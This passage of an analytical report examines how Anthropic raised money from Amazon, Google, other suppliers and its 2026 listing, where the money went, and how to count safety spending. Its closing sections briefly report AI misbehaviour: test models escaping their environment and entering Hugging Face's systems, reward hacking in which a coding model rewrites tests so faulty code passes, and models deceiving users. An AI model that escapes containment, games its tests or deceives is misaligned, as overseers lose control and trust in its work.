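| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | Not announced |
| November 2024 | Amazon | $4 billion | Not announced |
| March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion |
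| November 2025 | Nvidia and Microsoft | Up to $10 billion and $5 billion | Not announced |
| February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion later | $350 billion before the new money |
| April 2026 | Google | $10 billion, and up to $30 billion later | $350 billion before the new money |
| May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion |
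| November 2026 | Public share sale | $93.5 billion | About $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with all promised shares |
| November 2026 | Private placement with seven suppliers | $26 billion | Same price per share |

Adding up the rows would overstate what Anthropic received because several amounts are upper limits. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also indicates that the May 2026 figure of $65 billion included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. It is safer to use Lichtenberg's totals, which show that just before the listing Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion.

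### How a cloud company's investment works

An investment fund buys shares in a lab and waits for them to rise in value. A cloud company that invests can also earn money when the lab uses the cash to rent computing capacity from it.

Google and Amazon made part of their investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon lent $6.2 billion and can convert it into 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. At the listing price of $83, those shares were worth $152.8 billion. If Anthropic had failed instead, Amazon would have been a creditor, and creditors normally get paid before shareholders.

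FTC staff found that the agreements they studied required labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. They called this "circular spending" and thought it might be a way for the cloud companies to limit their possible losses. They cautioned that not every term they described applied to all three partnerships. In April 2026, Amazon made a similar deal with Anthropic, agreeing to invest up to $25 billion while Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. According to the headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026), Anthropic will use the money to buy Amazon chips.

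Suppose a cloud company invests *I* dollars, the lab spends a fraction *s* of the money on the company's services, and the company keeps a fraction *m* of that spending as profit. Then

effective cost of the shares = *I* × (1 − *s* × *m*)

If the cloud company invests $1 billion in Anthropic, gets $800 million of it back as sales and makes $300 million of profit on those sales, its net cost for the shares is $700 million. It could therefore pay $1 billion for a stake that an investment fund would value at $700 million and do as well as the fund. An outsider who saw the high price might think the cloud company was paying extra for Anthropic's mission.

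This argument holds only if the investment leads to a sale that Amazon would not otherwise have made. If Anthropic would have rented the same chips anyway, or if another customer was waiting for them, Amazon would have made the $300 million without investing, and the shares cost it the full $1 billion. That objection was weak in 2023, when Anthropic could have taken its business to several clouds. It is stronger for 2026, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the company's chips as "in such hot demand".

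Anthropic is also worth more to Amazon than what it pays as a customer, because it helps design Amazon's chips and advertises them by using them. Amazon designs Trainium as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips, and it needed a leading lab to show that Trainium could train frontier models. In November 2024, when Amazon was negotiating its second $4 billion investment, Silicon UK reported that Amazon wanted Anthropic to train on Amazon-designed chips as a condition. By April 2026, engineers from both companies were talking almost daily about the design of future chips, and Anthropic was training models on a cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips.

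Amazon and Google also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports that sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to about 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic reaches companies that already have an Amazon or Google account, and the cloud companies can offer a popular model alongside their own.

### No votes and no board seat

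Google and Amazon hold a class of Anthropic stock that has no votes. Anthropic states in its S-1 that the holders of this class are mainly "strategic business partners". Strategic investors like these invest partly to gain a customer, a supplier or access to technology. The shares generally become voting shares if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

The CMA examined whether Google had influence by other means. Google had the right to consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Google had no board seat, and as far as Anthropic knew, none of the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust had ever worked for Google. The CMA also considered whether Anthropic depended on Google for computing, distribution or money. In November 2024 it concluded that Google did not have "material influence", the weakest kind of control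 that can bring a deal under UK merger law. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA gave particular weight to the non-exclusive contracts, which let Anthropic buy computing and sell Claude elsewhere. Amazon had received UK clearance two months earlier. Anthropic welcomed the Google decision and described itself as an independent company, the East Anglian Daily Times reported.

That decision is about Anthropic as it was in 2024. The company now sells a much larger share of its product through cloud platforms, and it warns in its final prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Lina Khan, who ran the FTC when it began its inquiry, said when Anthropic listed that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

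Google and Amazon had an antitrust reason to accept stakes in Anthropic without voting rights. A large voting stake in a competitor would invite a merger investigation, and the CMA treated the lack of votes as a point in Google's favour. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement with Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, when Microsoft also took non-voting stock in a rival. Investors who believe in a lab's mission might accept weak voting rights because they trust the founders, but the cloud companies' lack of votes is poor evidence that they trusted Anthropic to be careful.

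### What Google and Amazon were paying for

Amazon's statement of April 2026 mentions "responsible AI development" once, between "rapid innovation" and "delivering results for customers". The rest is about chips, data centres and Amazon's cloud customers. Jassy said that Anthropic's promise to use Trainium for the next decade "reflects the progress we've made together on custom silicon". If Amazon had valued Anthropic's caution at billions of dollars, it would have had little reason not to say so, although a press release doesn't have to list every motive.

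The conditions attached to the money are better evidence than the press release, because Amazon and Google had to negotiate them. Anthropic filed many of the contracts with its S-1, with the most sensitive numbers blacked out. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity. Neither condition concerns safety. By contrast, Open Philanthropy, which funded OpenAI in 2017 because it was worried about AI risk, asked for a board seat.

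The price is also evidence against a premium for safety. Both companies bought in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, the same as in the February round. Bloomberg reported that other investors had by then offered to buy at more than $800 billion. At $800 billion, the shares that Amazon got for $5 billion would have cost about $11.4 billion. The parties may have settled the price before the higher offers arrived, but Bloomberg took the lower price as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than others. Anthropic was struggling to serve all its customers and needed chips, which gave companies that had them bargaining power.

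Anthropic had too little revenue to explain the first investments in it. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), which includes a ChatGPT-written analysis of the filing, gives revenue of $41 million for 2023. Amazon promised about a hundred times that amount in the same year, so it must have been paying for something it expected later.

Rivalry with Microsoft probably helps explain why Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. Microsoft had backed OpenAI, the most famous AI lab, since 2019 and had it as a cloud customer. Amazon and Google could see that training and running AI models would become a very large part of the cloud business, and Anthropic was the strongest independent lab that Microsoft had not already backed. Google's investment also hedges against Claude beating its own Gemini models, since Google owns a good part of Anthropic. Rivalry explains less of the later deals, because Microsoft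 itself began investing in Anthropic in November 2025. By then every large cloud company wanted a share of Anthropic's spending.

The safety reputation may still have played a role. Google signed its first agreement when Anthropic had no product, so it had to judge the team, and a reputation for careful research may have made the team look better. Cloud companies also sell to banks, hospitals and governments, and would rather not resell a model that embarrasses them. But their statements and contracts don't show how much the reputation mattered.

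Anthropic's safety reputation more plausibly contributed through its staff. Many early researchers chose the company because of its attitude to AI risk, and they built the models that Google and Amazon wanted. If this is right, the reputation helped cause the investments even if it was never one of the investors' reasons. It would have brought in capital at the normal price, by making Anthropic a better company to invest in.

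### Revenue and the later rounds

By 2025 investors could see that Anthropic's products sold. In December the company was heading for a run rate, or annual revenue at its latest pace, of close to $10 billion (Kahn, 2025, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*). Investors then valued it at $183 billion, about 18 times that figure. By the end of October 2026 the run rate was about $81 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). The listing a few weeks later valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it had promised, which is between 18 and 19 times the run rate.

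So the valuation and the sales both grew about eightfold. The comparison is slightly off because investors set the $183 billion valuation in September 2025, when Anthropic was selling much less than it was in December. They therefore paid more for each dollar of sales than buyers did at the listing. Either way, growth in sales is enough to explain the rise in Anthropic's value, leaving none of it to credit to the company's reputation. In August 2025, Anthropic told investors that revenue could reach $70 billion in 2028, and by 2026 it was already selling at a faster annual pace.

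Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, shortly after the round at $380 billion. If investors had been paying a lot for the company's caution, the change should have lowered what they would pay, but three months later they paid two and a half times as much. This is only a rough test, because sales were rising fast enough to hide a moderate negative effect on the valuation. The policy may still have been worth something to investors, but a very large effect is unlikely.

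Safety may also have helped produce the sales. Anthropic suggests in its S-1 that its safety positioning may attract business customers, and Dario Amodei told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability". Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. A reputation for safety would then attract capital indirectly, by bringing in customers whose revenue attracts investors. But Kahn thought Claude was winning business customers largely because it was better at the tasks they cared about, especially coding. Salesforce's customers also wanted a secure product, not necessarily a lab that worried about catastrophe.

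### The listing

Anthropic sold shares in two ways in November 2026, and press reports often combined them. In the public offering, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their stock. Separately, seven companies bought 313 million non-voting shares at the same price, for $26 billion.

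Some published totals are lower because they date from before the banks used their option to buy extra shares. For example, *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave $81.3 billion for the public offering. With the extra shares, the two sales raised $119.5 billion, and both figures are records.

All seven companies in the private placement sell things that Anthropic needs, directly or through others. Cape Fear Advisors lists what each one paid:

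- Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each.
- AMD, which makes chips that compete with Nvidia's, bought $2.5 billion.
- Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft bought $1 billion each.
- TSMC, which manufactures most advanced chips, bought $500 million.

Some of these purchases came out of supply deals. AMD's counted towards a promise it had made when Anthropic agreed to buy its hardware, and Google was using an option from its April financing. Nvidia invested even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had clashed publicly with Anthropic over its support for limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic defends partly on grounds of safety and security. Nvidia evidently wanted the shares or the customer enough to overlook Anthropic's support for a policy that cost Nvidia sales.

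The motives of buyers in the public offering are harder to know, because there were thousands of them and they didn't have to give reasons. Institutional investors reportedly ordered about $400 billion of shares, roughly five times the $81.3 billion on offer before the banks used their option. The final price was above the advertised range of $70 to $78 but well below what Anthropic had hoped for. Dina reports that guidance to investors six weeks earlier had pointed to a valuation of close to $2 trillion.

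Even investors willing to pay extra for safety could hardly have moved the price. Suppose such investors ordered $5 billion of shares and valued each share 29% more highly than everyone else because they required an annual return of 17% over ten years instead of 20%. They would have accounted for little more than 1% of the $400 billion in orders. In a simple model where each group affects the price in proportion to its money, they would have added about 30 cents to an $83 share. Investors often order more than they expect to get, so the true effect might be two or three times larger, but that would still be less than a dollar a share.

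Anthropic's S-1 suggests that the company did not expect a safety premium from the stock market. Anthropic disclosed on the first page that its directors must weigh investors' interests against a public benefit, but Mowshowitz thought that the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Companies and their bankers write such documents with buyers in mind. If Anthropic and its bankers had believed that investors would pay more for a lab willing to lose money for safety, they would have had every reason to emphasize that willingness. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, and listed its public benefit status as a reason some investors might discount the stock.

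### How other labs raised money

Labs can raise large amounts of capital without a strong safety reputation. OpenAI lost many of its best-known safety researchers in 2024, yet Martin Cid Magazine reports that it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in 2026. That is more than Anthropic raised in its two large private rounds that year, although Anthropic ended up with the higher valuation.

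In 2025, researchers at rival labs criticized Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, for releasing a powerful model without the usual safety documentation. xAI raised $20 billion the following January. Its parent company, SpaceX, raised $75 billion at its stock market listing in June 2026, according to Dina. xAI's January round is the better comparison because investors in the listing were also buying into SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses.

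Two start-ups raised billions before they had anything to sell. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. The company raised $1 billion that September and $2 billion in April 2025. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in July 2025.

| Lab | Round | Valuation | Product at the time | Safety reputation |
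|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion, May 2026 | $965 billion | Claude | Strong |
| OpenAI | $122 billion, 2026 | $852 billion | ChatGPT | Weakened by the departures of 2024 |
| xAI | $20 billion, January 2026 | About $230 billion | Grok | Weak |
| Safe Superintelligence | $2 billion, April 2025 | $32 billion | None | Safety is its stated purpose |
| Thinking Machines | $2 billion, July 2025 | $12 billion | None | Some, through its staff |

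OpenAI and xAI have each raised tens of billions of dollars without being known as the careful lab. This doesn't mean that investors place no value on caution, because both labs had other attractions. OpenAI had the most popular AI product in the world, and Musk had a record of making early investors rich and could put in money of his own. A stronger safety reputation might have got either lab slightly better terms, but the totals raised wouldn't show that.

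The two start-ups are more alike. Both had famous founders who had recently left OpenAI, neither had a product, and they raised the same amount within three months of each other. Investors valued the one named for safety at $20 billion more, but its safety reputation may not account for the difference.

The valuation gap between Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines is an unreliable measure of what a safety reputation is worth. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at about $5 billion in September 2024 and $32 billion seven months later. Its name and stated purpose hadn't changed, so something else must have added $27 billion, which is more than the whole gap between the two start-ups. Investors may have seen promising research or become keener on AI. Sutskever was also one of the most celebrated researchers in the field, with a part in several of its main breakthroughs, and many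 investors would have backed him whatever he called his company. Thinking Machines isn't a clean example of a lab without a safety reputation either, since John Schulman and Lilian Weng had both led safety work at OpenAI before they joined it.

Safe Superintelligence's fundraising counts against the idea that a strong public commitment to safety frightens investors away. Its founders promised to put off revenue indefinitely, a bigger commercial sacrifice than Anthropic has offered, and still raised $3 billion in less than a year. Investors may have believed in the safety goal, or they may have thought that the first company to build a superintelligence will make an enormous amount of money and that one with no customers to serve might get there sooner.

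This comparison also leaves out labs that tried to raise money and failed. The table would overstate how useful a safety reputation was if several safety-minded founders gave up in 2023 because no fund would back them, and understate it if several reckless founders did. A better comparison would follow every lab that sought money in a given year and record the terms of each offer it received, including those it turned down. Venture capital firms have some of those records but seldom publish them.

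## What the money bought

Anthropic has spent more on compute than on anything else, and has probably used most of it to develop models rather than to serve customers. But by the middle of 2026 it had used little of its investors' money. It had raised about $141 billion and still held about $131 billion. It planned to spend several times that amount on computing capacity in the years ahead.

### What Anthropic said the money was for

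Anthropic usually gave a short public description of what it would do with new money.

| Funding | Stated uses |
|---|---|
| May 2021, $124 million | Research on large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust |
| April 2022, $580 million | Infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of large models |
| May 2023, $450 million | More products, support for companies using Claude, and safety research |
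| March 2025, $3.5 billion | Next-generation models, more compute, research on interpretability and alignment, and international expansion |
| September 2025, $13 billion | Capacity for business customers, safety research, and international expansion |
| February 2026, $30 billion | Frontier research, product development and infrastructure |
| November 2026, public offering | Infrastructure, operating costs, and hiring or keeping staff |

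The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), which summarizes the possible uses Anthropic gave in its S-1.

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic described its funding almost entirely as money for making large models safer. From 2023 to 2025, it listed safety research alongside products and expansion. Its two lists from 2026 don't include safety research, although "frontier research" could cover it.

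The change in wording probably exaggerates the change in spending. Infrastructure for studying large models in 2022 would have been mostly compute, as it is now, but Anthropic presented it then as a way to study safety. The audience had also changed, since most of the money in 2022 came from people who said they were worried about AI, and by 2026 Anthropic was addressing fund managers and business customers. Still, Anthropic could easily have mentioned safety research, and the omission suggests that it didn't think these readers needed to hear about it.

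Anthropic was also more ambitious in private than in public. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch deck in which the company sought up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. Anthropic predicted in the deck that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

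When Anthropic announced the resulting round the following month, it talked about products and safety research. The announcement and the deck are compatible if, as Anthropic believes, a lab has to be at the frontier to do useful safety research. But the deck gave investors a reason to invest that had nothing to do with caution, which was owning part of a company that might win a race. Although pitch decks tend to promise too much, this one was a fairly good guide to what Anthropic did. Amazon and Google promised up to $6 billion between them before the end of 2023, and Anthropic went on to train much larger models.

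### Where the spending went in 2026

The S-1 is a much better source on spending than the announcements. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, nearly four times as much.

The split between research and serving customers is harder to establish. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that serving customers cost $2.4 billion and that Anthropic spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. These can't both be compute costs, because they add up to $12.1 billion, more than the $8.945 billion compute total that EconoTimes gives. The $9.7 billion is more likely the entire research and development expense, including salaries.

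On that reading, the first half of 2026 looks like this:

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Cost of serving customers | 2.4 |
| Research and development | 9.7 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | 4.9 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 |

Research and development took about 57% of operating costs, or 60 cents of every dollar of revenue. If all $2.4 billion spent on serving customers was for compute, about $6.5 billion, or 73% of total compute spending, went to other purposes, mainly research and development. The true share could be lower if Anthropic records the cost of serving free Claude users elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the share used for developing models in 2025 was about 60%.

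Subtracting that $6.5 billion from the research and development expense leaves about $3.2 billion for researchers' pay, data and other costs. This is the best estimate the published figures allow of what Anthropic spends on its technical staff, but it is rough. It excludes salespeople, lawyers and managers, whose pay is an unspecified part of the $4.9 billion.

That remainder also includes money that Anthropic never had available to spend. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's fee as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. An analyst at the data firm PitchBook put these cloud sales at 48% of first-half revenue, or about $7.8 billion, in EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026).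 If the cloud companies kept a fifth, about $1.6 billion of Anthropic's revenue went to them. Counting those fees as revenue makes the company look larger but doesn't change how much cash it has left.

Anthropic's revenue quickly overtook its compute costs. Tully reports that the company earned less than 70 cents for every dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than two dollars, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. Revenue grew by 47% in the next three months, but compute costs seem to have grown faster. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026), and Epoch AI puts compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, or about $1.70 of revenue per dollar of compute.

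Anthropic has to keep funding research to sustain its business. PitchBook found that models less than six months old generated 80% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped releasing better models, many of its customers would presumably move to a rival that hadn't. The company seems to expect this pressure to increase. As Mowshowitz reads the S-1, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Much of the research budget therefore has to go to capabilities work to maintain the revenue that funds the research.

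### Why the reported loss was so large

Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.748 billion for the first half of 2026, five times its revenue, but its operations generated $3.93 billion of cash over the same six months.

About 90% of the loss, $72.388 billion, came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar financing. Suppose a lab borrows $1 billion and lets the lender exchange the loan for 100 million shares. At $10 a share, the shares are worth as much as the loan. If the price rises to $50, the lender can claim shares worth $5 billion. A lab that carries the loan at market value must then report a $5 billion debt and record the $4 billion increase as an expense.

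A company with convertible notes reports bigger losses as investors value it more highly. These losses take no cash from the company, and the debt disappears once the lender takes the shares. Anthropic's valuation rose more than fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while Amazon was holding a large amount of its convertible notes. The resulting expense doesn't measure what Anthropic bought, but it does reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, who own less of the company than they would if it had waited and raised the same money at a higher share price.

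The operating loss, which excludes the revaluation, was $693 million. Together, the two leave about $7.7 billion of the net loss unexplained. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, attributes everything except the revaluation to compute, staff and research, but those are operating costs, and the operating loss is far too small to account for the remainder. Most of the $7.7 billion must have come from other non-operating items.

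Anthropic's preferred measure, adjusted operating income, shows a profit of $1.62 billion, but it leaves out several expenses, including the shares the company gives employees. Those shares are part of what Anthropic pays its staff, so the $693 million loss better shows whether revenue covered the full cost of running the company. Giving employees shares doesn't use up investors' cash, though, so the positive cash flow is a better guide to whether Anthropic had to spend the money it had raised.

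The revaluations continued after June. Michael Tsai's blog post *Anthropic S-1* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that the net loss for the first nine months, again mostly because of the notes, was $104 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion.

### Most of the money was still in the bank

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand. If so, it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned in more than five years.

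Other readings of the S-1 broadly support this. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, gives more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at 30 June, about $10 billion less than the total raised. Fried elsewhere mentions more than $134 billion in "cash and similar securities". Blake's figure of $112.4 billion is lower because it covers only cash and its closest equivalents, leaving out investments that Anthropic could sell within months. Tully's figure of $122 billion is harder to explain, because it is also supposed to include short-term investments. Depending on which total is right, Anthropic had used between $7 billion and $19 billion, less than a seventh of what it raised.

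One reason is that most of the money had just arrived. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion in May, and no lab could have spent that much by the end of June. If investors had paid both amounts in full, the company had raised about $46 billion before 2026.

Anthropic also stopped needing investors to pay its bills. In the first half of 2026, it had about $3.45 billion of cash left over after capital spending of $482 million. Adding this to the $10 billion means it had used roughly $13.5 billion of investors' money by the end of 2025. About $5 billion of that was the gap between its 2025 spending of $9.7 billion and revenue of $4.5 billion.

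Investors' money still mattered. Suppose a company spends $10 billion of its investors' money developing a product, then makes a $10 billion profit from selling it. It has as much cash as it raised, but without the investors it would have had no product to sell. Anthropic was in a similar position. In 2022 it had no product, so investors paid for practically everything. Revenue covered less than a tenth of its compute and infrastructure costs in 2023 and a little under half of its spending in 2025. Its operations didn't begin to bring in more cash than they used until 2026.

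Even if Anthropic's safety reputation helped attract only the early money, it could still have had a large effect on what the company was able to build. Sympathetic investors supplied most of the $704 million raised in the first two rounds. Anthropic spent that money when it had no other funds, and the work it paid for led to Claude. The $704 million was less than 1% of what the company had raised by June 2026, but most of the money from the much larger later rounds was still unspent.

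Anthropic nevertheless kept raising more money. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that it was selling 956 million at $83. The extra 155 million shares brought in about $12.9 billion, more than the company had used, on balance, since it was founded. It clearly didn't need that money for the year's bills, and the best explanation for raising it is the computing contracts.

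### How large the compute commitments are

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from about $265.6 billion to nearly $900 billion, mainly because they include different things and date from different times.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $265.6 billion | Fixed or minimum payments at 30 June 2026 |
| About $441 billion | The part of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, from Tully |
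| At least $475 billion | Purchases of cloud computing, from Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Cloud services, computing and infrastructure over ten years, from a draft of the S-1 |
| $630 billion to $637 billion | The full value of the large contracts, from Tully and Fried |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing and chip leases, from Kahn |
| About $800 billion | All compute commitments in the October S-1, from Mowshowitz |
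| Nearly $900 billion | Computing commitments in November, from The Straits Times |

The $518 billion figure comes from a Reuters report on the draft. BNN Bloomberg published the report as *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), five days before Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly.

The narrowest figure, $265.6 billion, covers what Anthropic must pay even if it uses none of the capacity. Tully's $441 billion is also for contracts that the company can't cancel. Some of the $175 billion difference may come from contracts that Anthropic signed between the end of June and the filing in October. Some may also come from contracts that can't be cancelled but don't fix the final bill, for example because the payments depend on when the supplier finishes building a data centre.

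Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029, at a rate that will reach $3.1 billion a month. But Fried notes that either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice once it was paying the full rate, it would owe roughly $9.3 billion for those three months. A total that includes the entire $120.5 billion is therefore a reasonable guide to what Anthropic plans to buy, but it overstates what the company would owe if its sales collapsed.

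The larger totals also include chips and unfinished deals. Michael Parekh's newsletter post *AI: Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill* (2026) breaks down the figure in the draft. It lists $111 billion for Google's cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's, $31 billion for Microsoft's, more than $160 billion for chips from Broadcom, and up to $150 billion for deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. Calling those last deals commitments is misleading because they were not yet agreed.

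These components roughly explain why the main totals differ. Kahn's $475 billion for cloud computing plus $160 billion for Broadcom's chips comes to $635 billion, close to the totals from Tully and Fried. Adding the $150 billion still under negotiation gives $785 billion, close to Mowshowitz's $800 billion. The match could be partly coincidental, since the figures come from different versions of the filing. By November the total had grown to nearly $900 billion. The Straits Times reports that some of the capacity depended on financing outside Anthropic's control.

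The fixed obligations are the best measure of how much financial danger Anthropic is in, while the broader totals are more useful for judging what the company intends to become. Spending $800 billion over ten years would average $80 billion a year, about twice the rate at which Anthropic was paying for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### What investors' money does for the contracts

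Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in June, enough to cover about half of its $265.6 billion in fixed obligations without selling anything. The public offering and the private placement raised about $117.6 billion more before fees, bringing the total to roughly $249 billion. That is almost enough to cover those obligations, though Anthropic has signed more contracts since June.

The payments fall due over many years, so most of the investors' money is still in the bank. But it has already helped Anthropic, because a supplier that builds data centres for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay. Without such a large reserve, Anthropic would probably have had to accept smaller contracts, pay more for the capacity or find somebody to guarantee its payments.

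Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash it needs for these contracts. Kahn reports that many of its customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future business. Anthropic's fixed obligations were about 25 times as large. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one or two of them would hurt revenue.

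A company that contracts for chips can decide how to use them. Anthropic could use the capacity to serve customers, train a more capable model or run safety experiments, and it could change the mix at any time. But it has to pay for the capacity however it uses it, and safety experiments don't usually bring in revenue. Unless Anthropic is willing to run down its reserves, it has to use enough of the capacity for products and new models to pay for the rest, and the revenue it needs grows as it commits to buy more.

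This is the best reason to think the money has mostly bought capability. It isn't conclusive, because a company with $249 billion can also afford a very large safety programme. One percent of that sum is about $2.5 billion, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its first two rounds combined.

### What the accounts leave out

Reports on the S-1 give no separate figure for safety. They list costs under headings such as research and development, serving customers, and compute and infrastructure, and safety work can fall under any of them. Research and development includes both researchers who study whether Claude deceives people and researchers who make it better at writing code, along with the chips they use. Filters that stop people from misusing Claude run while it serves customers, so their cost may appear under that heading.

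Strauss and O'Reilly's *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for not disclosing how much it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft individually, or how much it earns through each. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the money Amazon and Google invested went back to them as payment for computing, or how much of Anthropic's compute bill is profit for companies that own shares in it.

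No accounts could show what a particular investor's money bought, because money is fungible. A sum given for one purpose frees other money for another. Suppose a lab plans to spend $100 million on safety research, and an investor gives it $50 million on condition that the money is spent on that research. The lab can spend the investor's $50 million and $50 million of its own on safety, as planned, and spend the $50 million it has saved on a larger model. It has kept its word, and its records would show that the investor paid for safety research. To know what the investment changed, one would have to know what the lab would have spent without it.

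Anthropic could publish the share of its chips that goes to safety research, since it must have some way of dividing them among its research teams. There would be plenty of room for argument about which teams to count, but the share would be more informative than the single research and development expense of $9.7 billion.

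## How much of the spending is safety work

No reliable public figure exists for the share of staff, compute or money that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind gives to safety work. The few estimates suggest that the share is small, but they are too crude to rank the labs. Better estimates are hard to make, partly because the labs are secretive and partly because even people with full access to a lab's accounts could disagree about which of its projects are safety work.

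### Where safety work ends

Safety work has a different purpose from capabilities work, which is meant to make models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. But one project can serve both purposes.

Safety work can be counted broadly, as everything with a safety purpose, or narrowly, as only the work that a lab interested only in profit would have skipped. The narrow count is better evidence of a lab's priorities, but it requires guessing what that hypothetical lab would do.

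Training from human feedback is probably the hardest case to classify. People pick the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the lab trains the main model to produce outputs that the second model rates highly. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, used this method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip. They wanted AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down, which is a safety aim. OpenAI later used human feedback to turn language models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions, including ChatGPT. By the narrow count, the method was safety research in 2017 but ordinary product development a few years later.

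Interpretability research, which looks inside a model to work out why it produces its outputs, may also be gaining commercial value. It could reveal that a model is deceiving its users. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity while it works and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. But Fortune points out that businesses also have an interest in what Anthropic hopes to learn from this research. A lab's spending on interpretability becomes weaker evidence of its priorities as customers become willing to pay more for the research.

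Only some security spending should count as safety work. Protecting model weights keeps them away from criminals, but it also protects the lab's most valuable property. If a profit-seeking lab would spend $300 million on security and a careful one spends $500 million, the narrow count should include only the extra $200 million. Controls that stop a model from getting out are closer to pure safety work. OpenAI tightened its controls after models it was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems. But any company would have commercial reasons to stop its software from breaking into another company's systems.

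Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to classify as safety work because they don't improve the model. They can also be expensive for a lab. After a test in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, so it began monitoring Astra whenever the model used tools. But a lab can use the same test to measure a skill it hopes to sell to security companies.

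Some safety research, such as work on reward hacking, also makes a model more useful. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. A coding model might rewrite the tests so that its faulty program passes. Safety researchers worry that more capable models will cheat in more dangerous ways, and customers want a program that works. Leaving this research out of safety spending would penalize a lab for finding safety methods that customers like, but including all of it would let a lab count much of its product development as safety work.

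The choice between the two counts can matter more than any difference between labs. Here is how they might treat a lab that spends $100 million on research and development:

| Work | Spending ($ million) | Broad count | Narrow count |
|---|---|---|---|
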